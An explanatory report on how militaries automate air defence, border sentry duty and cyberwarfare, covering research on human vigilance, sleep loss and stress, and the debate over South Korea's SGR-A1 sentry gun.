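# Automation of armed sentry duty, anti-aircraft fire control and cyberwarfare: what militaries hand to machines and why

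## The tasks being automated and the reasons militaries give

Armed forces have automated parts of three jobs: guarding borders with guns, shooting down aircraft and missiles, and attacking or defending computer networks. The machines range from ship guns that open fire without an order to AI programs that hunt for intruders on a network. Almost all of them leave some steps to people, and much of the dispute over these weapons is about which steps people should keep.

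Militaries automated air defence first. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of at least 89 militaries that operate air defence systems, and the automation in many of those systems dates back to the Cold War. The political push for automation is more recent. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, issued a strategy under which it must become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 30 September 2026 it announced a new command for AI, drones and robots under a four-star officer, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026).

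### The steps of an engagement

Soldiers call the full process of dealing with one target an engagement. A person or machine has to detect the target, track its movement, identify it, decide whether to attack it, aim the weapon, fire, and check the result. Fire control is the equipment and calculations used to aim a weapon at a moving target and time the shot.

A machine can take over one of these steps, or part of one. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War worked out how far ahead of an aircraft to aim so that the shells would meet it. The gunner still found the aircraft, followed it by hand and pulled the trigger.

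A Ukrainian gun turret of 2026 is much more automated. It carries a 7.62 mm machine gun that can hit small drones at up to 800 metres, according to Unmanned Airspace. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*, the turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its flight path, and the operator "simply confirms the engagement with one button press". The machine handles detection, tracking and the hard part of aiming, while the operator decides whether to fire. The software can recognise a drone, but someone also has to know whose it is, and the ministry's description does not specify whether the operator or the machine makes that judgement. If the operator has only a moment to look, one button press may have to cover both identifying the target and deciding to fire.

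Larger air defence systems follow the same sequence with more equipment. According to Bode and Watts, a radar detects an object and a computer works out its speed and course. The computer compares these with zones that account for the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends an aircraft a signal and marks it friendly if the right coded reply comes back. The crew consults its rules of engagement, the standing orders on when it may use force, and judges whether the object is a threat. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by preset criteria. Then the launcher fires, with or without a person's approval, depending on how the crew has set the system.

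In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who runs the US Army's missile programmes, described how the Army transfers operators' tasks to software. Golden Dome is the planned American homeland missile shield. The Army lists every function that operators perform at their terminals. For each one, it defines the data that prompt the operator to act and writes down the rule by which a good operator would decide, which programmers then turn into software. The software must return the decision to a person at set "trigger points", so where the Army puts those points largely determines which decisions people still make.

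South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2022) divided its automation plan by kind of thinking. Surveillance systems were to handle recognition by 2023, combat systems were to add judgement by 2027, and command systems were to add decision-making from 2028. The ministry called the last stage full autonomy, although the systems it listed there include a decision aid for commanders.

The sequence also fits computer networks, though loosely. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads the defence of American military networks, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that his organisation uses AI to spot and block malware that nobody has seen before. His testimony, *Statement for the Record* (Stanton, 2026), describes a boundary where machines inspect incoming traffic and block what they identify as hostile, a step that corresponds to firing a weapon. Mistakenly cutting off a legitimate user does far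 less harm than mistakenly firing a missile, which is one reason network defenders can let machines act alone more readily than missile crews can.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role refer to a "loop", the weapon's cycle of observing and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that shot. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires, and no one can approve or stop the shot.

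Official and academic definitions differ at the edges. The American ones, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out, turn on who picks the target: a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, or "in the loop", if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Whether an operator who confirms the turret's choice has "selected" the drone is open to argument. Bode and Watts are stricter. They use a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

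1. A person deliberates about a specific target before attacking.
2. A person chooses from a list that a program suggests.
3. A program picks the target and a person must approve.
4. A program picks the target and a person has limited time to veto.
5. A program picks the target and attacks with no person involved.

They count the third level as "on the loop", although the weapon still waits for approval. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, approval and veto become hard to tell apart, because the operator has no time to form an independent view in either case. This is a good objection, and it limits what can be learned from the labels. "In the loop" means only that a person must act before the weapon fires, however much or little that person knows or has time to consider.

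A single weapon can also move between these positions. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires within limits the crew has set. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the US Army restricted the automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the resulting manual, which says crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide" (hitting one's own side). Against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, crews may choose the mode, and such engagements "are typically conducted in the automatic mode". An aircraft has people in it and may be friendly, whereas a ballistic missile carries nobody and leaves very little time. Because the same battery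 can have a person in the loop for one target and on the loop for the next, it makes little sense to say whether the Patriot is an autonomous weapon without specifying the mode.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and agents

Most air defence automation since the 1970s runs on fixed rules. Programmers decide in advance what speed, height and course mark an object as a threat, and which threats take priority. The system can respond to events, but only by choosing among the courses of action its programmers gave it. Bode and Watts compare it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which needs no great intelligence to change direction when its sensors detect a chair leg.

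Militaries came under pressure to build such systems as targets became faster. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles gave crews less time to react. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet missiles that flew low over the water. The American Phalanx, an automatic gun that serves as a ship's last defence, followed at the end of the 1970s.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers show a program many examples, and the program derives its own way of telling them apart. South Korea is fitting its border with cameras that use such software to distinguish people from animals, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. A fixed rule for this would be hard to write, since a crouching man and a deer can have much the same size and warmth. The drawback is that no one can read the rule the program has learned. Investigators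 can check whether a missile battery's threat criteria were too broad, but they must test a trained program on new cases. Battlefields keep producing cases that the training examples did not contain, as Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in work that Brookings quotes.

AI agents, the newest kind, are AI models that take a goal from a user, then plan and carry out a series of actions on a computer with little human direction. They suit cyberwarfare because the work already takes place on computers. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted by Cyber Daily, the US promises to adopt "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defence and disruption". The Department of War also wants agents in conventional fighting, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps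 in an engagement). Its Army was less sure of the technology a few months earlier. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (October 2025) reported that language models could not yet reason about space or follow a battle in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. That assessment is now more than a year old.

Officials often use "AI" for all of these kinds of software. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that weapons from 15 or 20 years earlier already contained the artificial intelligence of their time. It matters which kind of software a claim is about, because a good record for one kind is weak evidence that another will work well.

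### Six reasons, and what would test them

Militaries give several reasons for automating, often in one breath. They are separate claims, and a system can bear out one while failing another.

| Reason | The claim in a form evidence can test | Jobs that lean on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The machine completes the steps in the time the threat allows, and a person cannot | Air defence, cyberwarfare |
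| Steadiness | Hours, boredom and fear degrade a person's work and leave the machine's unchanged | Guard duty |
| Shortage of soldiers | Fewer people do the job equally well, counting supervisors and maintainers | Guard duty, cyber defence |
| Protection of soldiers | Fewer soldiers die or suffer wounds, and automation is the cause | Guard duty, front-line gun turrets |
| Saturation attacks | The defence stops more simultaneous attackers than a crew working by hand | Air defence |
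| Cost | The job costs less once development and upkeep are in the bill | None strongly |

Speed is the most common of the six reasons and covers at least three different things. Hill meant reaction time when he said that, given how fast missiles fly, "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, meant the pace of a whole battle when he said "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026). The Department of War's slogan, "speed wins", refers to how quickly it buys and fields AI. In the same memorandum, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend. Physics can settle Hill's claim for a particular missile and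 gun, but it doesn't support the department's claim, which is a bet about procurement.

In cyberwarfare, militaries usually cite volume along with speed as a reason for automation. Gen. Joshua Rudd, head of US Cyber Command, told senators in April 2026 that AI was "generating greater speed and scale" across the command's work. In his testimony, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), he applied this to exploiting other people's systems as well as to detecting attacks.

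In recent statements, officials tend to make the case for machines' steadiness indirectly. Lozano told Defense One that the basis of the Army's effort was "reducing the human cognitive load", and Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, who leads the Army's space and missile defence command, made the same point in August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Cognitive load here means having too much to take in at once, as an air defence crew does during an attack. Border guards have the opposite problem, long hours in which nothing happens, and the South Korean cameras address a version of it by reducing the false alarms that guards must answer. The US government has also claimed that machines can show better judgement, arguing in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated targeting can strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

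If people's tendency to tire and lose attention is a reason to automate, it is equally a reason against keeping a person on the loop to supervise the machine. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot accidents, wrote in 2017 that people are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of such work.

South Korea most plainly cites a shortage of soldiers. Its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said in April 2026 that the country "can no longer maintain the old system" of troops along the fence, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and his ministry plans to cut the guard-post force from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. The US Army also wants smaller crews. A launcher now needs at least two or three soldiers, and Lozano described boxed missiles that someone would check every couple of weeks. Defense One noted that small crews have a drawback,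 because people who have left the watching to software need time to catch up before they can decide anything. In cyber defence, skilled people are scarce. Rudd called his forces "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment", and Stanton said automatic blocking frees his best defenders for the serious intrusions.

Militaries can protect soldiers by moving the gunner away from the gun, or by giving troops a weapon that shoots down incoming threats. The Ukrainian ministry says its turret protects troops in the second way. Moving the gunner away requires only a camera, a motor and a cable, so a fall in casualties after an army installs remote-controlled guns is not evidence for automating the decision to fire. But if an enemy can jam the connection between operator and weapon, a weapon that keeps working alone has an advantage, and Small Wars Journal lists this among Ukraine's motives.

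A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle one by one. Lozano had this in mind when he spoke of "multiple massed threats". His claim is about capacity, and it can hold even when a person would have ample time to deal with any single target. Bode and Watts track the response time of 28 air defence systems and the number of targets each can follow or engage at once. They use both as rough measures of how far human control has shrunk, since a crew that faces many targets in a few seconds cannot weigh each one.

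Of the reasons for automation, cost has the least official support. Brig. Gen. Kurt Helphinstine of the US Seventh Air Force praised "cost-efficient, massed autonomous systems" in a statement to Stars and Stripes, but he was writing about cheap drones that overwhelm an enemy's defences. Showing that an automated sentry gun or missile battery saves money would mainly require comparing the price of the equipment and its upkeep with the pay of the soldiers it replaces.

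## How people perform on watch, without sleep and under fire

The argument that machines are steadier than people rests on two claims. The first is that people guard, aim and identify targets less well when they are bored, tired or afraid. Researchers have tested this since the Second World War and it is broadly true, although the size of the loss varies widely by task. The second is that a machine would do the same job better, which studies of people alone can't settle.

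### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams.

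Mackworth's test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, isolated the most monotonous part of radar watching. A six-inch pointer moved the same distance around a blank white face every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest in between.

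People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance did not recover as they kept watching. Shalev calls the drop drastic, but the National Research Council chapter reports a more modest fall in accuracy of about 10 percent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments confirmed it and found that at least half of the total loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

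A watcher can miss a signal for two reasons. He may fail to notice it, or he may notice something and decide that it isn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing the hit rate H, the share of real signals that the watcher reports, with the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless events that he reports as signals:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so a rate of 50% gives zero. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, where zero means guessing and 3 is close to perfect. The second, c, measures caution and rises as the watcher becomes less willing to report anything.

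Suppose a guard starts his watch by catching 80% of intruders and raising the alarm at 10% of harmless movements. An hour later he catches 60% and raises the alarm at 3%. His d′ is 2.1 both times, so he can tell intruders from harmless movements as well as before. His c has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 because he has learned that intruders are rare and now wants more evidence before he raises the alarm.

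According to the chapter, many experiments found this pattern, and a real loss of sensitivity seems to occur only in very demanding conditions, such as faint signals or a fast stream of events. That weakens the contrast between a human whose performance fades and a machine whose performance stays constant, because a machine's level of caution also has to be set. Whoever installs a surveillance camera must choose how much evidence triggers an alarm, and requiring more evidence gives the guards fewer false alarms but misses more intruders.

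Real posts are also more complicated than Mackworth's clock, and experiments with complicated displays have produced conflicting results. In one experiment the chapter reviews, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onwards. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout.

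### Going without sleep

During Hell Week, a stage of US Navy SEAL selection, trainees exercise around the clock and hardly sleep. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, treated it as the closest that military training comes to combat. All 89 men in the class volunteered. By Wednesday night, 68 were still in training and had slept for an hour and a half since Sunday. The researchers gave each of them a placebo or 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine, then repeated tests that the men had taken before the week began.

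In the watch-keeping test, a faint dot appeared on a screen for two seconds, about once a minute. Before Hell Week the men caught 90% of the dots. After three days they caught 53% on average across the four groups, and those on the placebo caught 39.5%. False alarms nearly tripled. The men had probably lost some ability to tell a dot from an empty screen, because greater caution alone would have reduced false alarms. But part of the increase came from slower reactions, since the researchers counted late responses as false alarms.

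The men also shot worse after three days. Lying down with the rifle on sandbags, they fired a laser at a small target that represented a man at 100 metres. They missed 17.5% of the time, took 50% longer to aim, and scattered their shots more than twice as widely.

These are large losses, but it's hard to say what caused them. Every man went through lost sleep, hard exercise and the strain of selection at the same time, and the experiment had no comparison group that only lost sleep. The combination may resemble a bad week of war, but it's a poor guide to how a border guard performs at the end of a double shift.

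Inexperience may explain some of the bad shooting. Of the trainees who gave their shooting history, 79% had never taken a basic rifle qualification test. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* found no effect on shooting accuracy and suggests that long practice protects a shooter's aim. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* describes earlier live-fire work in which conventional troops lost accuracy when short of sleep but special forces did not.

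Lack of sleep seems to impair soldiers' judgment about whom to shoot sooner than it impairs their aim. In a 2019 experiment by Smith and colleagues, 15 soldiers slept two hours a night for two nights. After the first night they were worse at telling friend from foe, but their accuracy in hitting enemy targets did not clearly change after either night. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on aim. The experiment is one of 14 in *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review of people in mentally demanding jobs. Short sleep reliably worsened their performance on simple vigilance tests, but not necessarily on tasks drawn from their own work.

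*Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (University of Texas at Austin, 2009) describes a test that required 49 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to combine several cues at a glance. The 28 who slept between sessions improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, while the 21 who stayed awake slipped by 2.4 points. One missed night therefore set them back by less than seven points relative to their classmates, much less than the SEAL trainees lost.

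The review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* helps explain these differences. After a short time without sleep, people still do well on complicated tasks with clear rules, apparently because the task interests them and they make an extra effort. They do worse when something unexpected happens or when they have to revise a plan. This complicates the case for automation, because the work with clear rules is the easiest to hand to software, and tired people already do it comparatively well. Software may also handle unexpected events badly.

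Evidence from real operations is thinner. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* (2025) cites an anonymous survey of 679 soldiers in Afghanistan, in which soldiers who slept too little had a higher risk of accidents and mistakes. The soldiers reported their own sleep and errors, and the most dangerous postings may have caused both the lack of sleep and the errors.

### Fear and the wrong target

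US Army researchers put 79 male soldiers in a virtual street where armed figures walked towards them (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*). Each figure's camouflage marked it as a friend or an enemy, and the soldier either fired or let it pass. In one session a belt gave the soldier an electric shock after every mistake, and in the other it only vibrated. The researchers also blended the two camouflage patterns on some figures to make them hard to identify.

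The threat of a shock made the soldiers less confident and led them to decide slightly earlier, but it didn't make them worse at telling friend from enemy. Unclear camouflage did make them worse at it. With the vibrating belt, soldiers fired on 11% of friendly figures when the pattern was clear and 29% when it was only 65% clear. With the shock belt, the figures were 12% and 27%. Uncertainty also made them more willing to shoot in general. A machine would feel no fear, but its camera would record the same unclear pattern.

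The belt did not frighten the soldiers much, though. Their anxiety scores stayed in the range classed as low or none, and their hearts beat about 90 times a minute during the shooting task, compared with 83 with the vibrating belt. Cantelon and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier experiments with shocks did find more shots at friendly targets. But in some experiments with unpredictable shocks, people under threat were better at holding back.

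The August 2026 review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* covers 15 studies. In some, a cannon fired plastic pellets at officers' legs, and the officers' self-rated anxiety more than doubled. In another, with an armed attacker, average heart rate rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute. In yet another, shooting accuracy fell from 85% to 80% under return fire. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (2026) found an average accuracy loss of 14.8% under pressure, but only a slight rise in wrong decisions. Fear therefore appears to impair aim more than it impairs the choice of target.

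Error rates also depend heavily on the design of the experiment. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers fired on 40% of the targets they should have spared, whether or not they were mentally tired beforehand. Most of the targets in that test were hostile, and the soldiers fell into a rhythm of firing. In the realistic simulations of *Heart rate of fire* (2024), people fired wrongly in about 20% of cases in two kinds of scenario and about 6% in a third. No single figure describes how often people shoot the wrong target, so comparing a machine's error rate with a human one tells us little unless both come from the same test.

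### Recognising a face after an interrogation

Military survival schools, where instructors interrogate trainees in a mock prison camp, can frighten people in ways that a university laboratory cannot. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested whether 509 trainees could later recognise their interrogator. In the first of four studies, each trainee went through one harsh interrogation and one mild one, then tried to pick out each interrogator from a live line-up. Trainees correctly identified 62% of the mild interrogators and 30% of the harsh ones.

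*The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* (Marr, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the gap also appeared when the researchers used photographs. Trainees who felt certain were right no more often than those who had doubts, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource*. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on an operator's confidence as a check.

Marr and colleagues point out that the trainees had gone 48 hours without food or sleep. Since all of them were hungry and exhausted, deprivation alone can't explain why the harsh interrogators were harder to recognise. But it may have widened the gap, and rested people might have recognised both kinds of interrogator better.

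Later work supports the same conclusion, though it does not repeat the experiment exactly. In a follow-up published in 2013, Morgan's team found that misleading information could alter the memories that more than 800 survival-school trainees had of very recent events, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Ah yes, I remember it well*. *United Nations hostage simulation reveals how biased instructions skew eyewitness identifications* (Dolan, 2024) describes a staged hostage-taking after which few participants identified the right person.

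Specialists still disagree about how stress affects memory. Marr and colleagues surveyed 37 researchers who study eyewitnesses and 36 who study basic memory processes. Large majorities of both groups agreed that very high stress harms testimony. But 78% of the basic researchers thought that stress during an event improves memory of it, compared with only 32% of the eyewitness researchers. Differences in the type and severity of the stress may explain part of this gap. All of the recognition research applies much more to a checkpoint guard looking for a wanted man than to a radar operator.

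The survival-school and shock-belt experiments have opposite weaknesses. Laboratory researchers can change one thing at a time, but ethics committees limit how much fear and pain they may cause, and participants know that nobody will die. Fear is stronger in the field, but its effects are hard to separate from those of hunger, cold and exhaustion. Neither setting reproduces a soldier's belief that a wrong decision will kill him or a friend. Laboratory results may therefore understate what combat does to people, although experienced troops might cope better than student volunteers or recruits.

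### What rest, shorter watches and practice recover

Much of the decline in performance on watch is easy to reverse. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break. He also had some people wait for a telephone call while they watched the pointer. Waiting made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came, an hour in, and the experimenter urged them to try harder. This suggests that part of the decline comes from reduced effort. Warning people that an aircraft had entered a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect.

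Better equipment also helps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people catch more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), or combine sound with a picture. In one experiment, once several hundred practice trials had made a task automatic, people performed it without any decline. People who trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals became rare. An army could apply that result by giving border guards drills with many intruders.

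Caffeine is a partial remedy for lost sleep. In the Hell Week experiment, men who took 300 mg caught 61% of the dots, far more than the placebo group but well below the 90% they had caught when rested. The caffeine had no clear effect on their shooting or short-term memory. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* notes that police officers who had practised against armed opponents firing coloured soap cartridges lost less accuracy in such a fight than officers who had not. Specialists doubt that professional training protects memory in the same way. In the survey by Marr and colleagues, 64% of laypeople but fewer than a fifth of experts thought that stress affects the memory of trained professionals less.

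These remedies require more people. If guards alternate half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest, each post needs two guards instead of one. An army that is short of soldiers, such as South Korea's, would struggle to provide them. The shortage of soldiers may therefore be a stronger reason to use a machine on a quiet border than any fixed limit on human attention.

Another option is to let the machine take over only when the person tires. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, used laboratory tasks and simulated shooting and flight to test how the body's signals change with fatigue. Pupil size was one of the better indicators. The US Army wants helicopters that read such signals and take on more of the flying when a pilot's performance is about to slip. The researchers consider the method ready for trials in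 more realistic settings, but a working system is still some way off.

### Marshall's riflemen

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American combat historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only about 15% of the men in a typical American infantry company of the Second World War fired at the enemy during a battle, and no more than a quarter in the best companies. He said he based this on interviews with some 400 companies soon after they fought. He believed most of the others stayed at their posts but could not bring themselves to shoot, from fear and a deep reluctance to kill. The figure became famous and influenced how the US Army trained riflemen after the war.

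Marshall almost certainly did not have data on how many soldiers fired. The historian Roger Spiller examined his papers for *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) and found no tallies. An officer who went with Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking whether men had fired. For *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), Robert Engen read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the Second World War. The officers did not describe men refusing to shoot, and some complained that their troops fired too much.

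Marshall's ratio is no basis for claiming that people are unreliable behind a gun. Even an accurate count of who fired would be hard to interpret, because a rifleman may hold his fire when he sees no target, when a comrade is in the way or when his job is to carry ammunition. And if many soldiers were reluctant to kill, a commander might see that as a defect for a machine to correct, but a civilian near the fighting would welcome it.

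### Arkin's case for better-behaved robots

In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team in Iraq asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines about their treatment of civilians in an anonymous survey. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would. Troops with high levels of anger or symptoms of mental illness were more likely to admit mistreatment.

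The team concentrated on combat units in an especially violent year, so the results do not represent the whole army. People may also have hidden what they did, in which case the true figure is higher than one in ten.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this survey as key evidence in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of research funded by the US Army. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid harm to civilians that is excessive for the military gain. Arkin argued that when soldiers break these laws, they often do so out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which robots don't feel. In his view, a robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime. He added that it can combine data from many sensors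 faster than a person can and need not cling to its first impression of events, an error that research on ship crews after 1988 made well known. He concluded that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would encode the laws of war and the rules of engagement as explicit constraints. Before each shot, it would compare the proposed attack with the constraints and block it if it broke any. Arkin did not think the technology was ready in 2009, and he later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard.

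Noel Sharkey replied that the governor works only if the hardest step, telling civilians from fighters, has already been done correctly. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) he argued that no sensor or program could do this reliably, particularly where fighters wear no uniform. A rule against shooting civilians doesn't protect a civilian whom the software has labelled a combatant. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, so whether his objection holds now depends on test results for particular systems. Judging whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone about to surrender is still much harder than recognising the rifle.

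Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. A soldier may spare someone out of pity or refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a robot without anger would also have no pity. The 2006 survey can't show whether this view or Arkin's is right, because the team asked about mistreatment but did not count the times compassion prevented it.

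A remote-controlled gun would also bring most of the benefits that Arkin expects from a robot's lack of fear, because its operator no longer has to shoot first to stay alive. The operator may still be angry or tired.

Evidence of human failings does not show that machines do better at the same task. The survey estimates how often soldiers behave badly, and the Hell Week tests show how much exhausted men miss. To conclude that a machine should take over, an army also needs the machine's error rate, measured on the same targets, in the same weather and with the same mix of friends and enemies. Cantelon and colleagues' blended camouflage would be a reasonable place to start, since an army could test a program on exactly the figures the soldiers saw. Arkin gives reasons to expect that a machine might make fewer errors in such a comparison, but no results from one.

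The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. A drowsy guard makes a mistake at one post on one night, and the guard at the next post may be alert. A fault in shared software can cause the same mistake at every post at once, and an enemy who finds it can keep exploiting it until someone fixes it.

A person still has to supervise the machine, and Hawley's warning about poor monitoring applies to that person too. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how air defence operators in this role also tend to lose track of the situation, and how their skills fade because they rarely use them. They may also come to trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias.

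## Sentry guns on the border between the Koreas

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about 250 km long and 4 km wide. South Korean conscripts watch it day and night from posts along its southern fence, and on most shifts nothing happens. Such uneventful watches produce the vigilance decrement. Two South Korean companies have built guns that can keep watch, and the government now plans to replace most of the guards on the fence with AI surveillance.

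### Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1

The South Korean government began funding the first of these guns, the SGR-A1, in 2003. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, had prototypes by 2006. The SGR-A1 is a fixed post about 1.2 metres tall that carries cameras and a machine gun.

Samsung Techwin's sales brochure *SGR series* describes two independent sets of cameras. One searches the ground with a low-light camera and a thermal camera. The other follows a target and measures its distance with a laser, so the machine can track one person while still searching for others. Either the software or the operator can choose the target, and the weapon is optional.

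Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015) adds that the machine can give a spoken warning and recognise a surrender, for instance when an intruder drops his weapon and raises his hands. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, however, a human operator takes over once the machine has found someone and speaks to the intruder through its audio equipment. Gibson's *Should killer robots be banned?* (2010) mentions equipment for exchanging army codes.

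The usual weapon is a Daewoo K3, a 5.56 mm light machine gun. Velez-Green gives the sensors a range of two miles (3.2 km) by day and one mile (1.6 km) at night, and the gun a range of 800 metres, which matches the K3's usual rating. These figures are more credible than the claim in Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* that the robot can identify and shoot a target more than two miles away, which seems to confuse the cameras' range with the gun's. Hills and trees would shorten these specified ranges on the border.

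In June 2010 the army installed a trial unit at a guard post in the central section of the border. It cost 400 million won, or $330,000, according to *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border*, a news report from that July. A defence ministry spokesman said the unit combined two robots, so the price of about $200,000 often given elsewhere may be for one. The trial unit also had a 40 mm grenade launcher, and people controlled both weapons from a remote command centre, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill*.

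Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that the army planned to put the robots at guard posts along the whole DMZ if the trial succeeded. The army apparently never did. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly in operation, but by 2017 SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired. SIPRI also states that South Korea never fielded it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. The ban is weak evidence for this, because both sides have kept guard posts inside the zone since the 1960s, and several 2010 news reports put the trial unit there too.

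Samsung argued that the machine would be steadier than a human guard. "Human soldiers can easily fall asleep," its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak told Stars and Stripes, in an interview quoted by Stilwell in *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*. Huh added that robots would not fear an attacker. Apparently the same Huh co-wrote *Intelligent surveillance and security robot systems* (Kim, Bae and Huh, 2010), which describes a related system at a national oil reserve. The paper argues that ordinary security cameras depend on the vigilance of the person at the screen, and that software can make up for that person's lapses. Lapses in attention are a reason to let a machine watch and raise the alarm, but a guard woken by the alarm can still decide whether to shoot.

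### The dispute over automatic fire

According to Gibson, Samsung Techwin openly advertised the robot's autonomy in 2006 and later removed the references from its website. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in a report on military robots, listed "autonomous firing of its weapon" among the South Korean system's abilities. Velez-Green found the same claim in Ronald Arkin's work and in several large news outlets. He also cited Myung Ho Yoo, the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make the decision. The inference is weak, because an engineer whose design left out automatic fire might have said the same thing.

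Samsung denied that the robot could fire on its own. In 2007 it told Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 Huh said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Samsung's brochure also describes an operator who works the weapon by remote control. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to protect Samsung, gave a similar account. It called the robot a "precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that could fire if a human gave the command. SIPRI came to a similar view in 2017, though it qualified its account with "reportedly".

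Velez-Green replied that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to automatic fire, given the bad press that "killer robots" attract. He may be right about the incentive. If Samsung would have denied it either way, its denial is weak evidence, and settling the question would require technical documents that the company has not made public.

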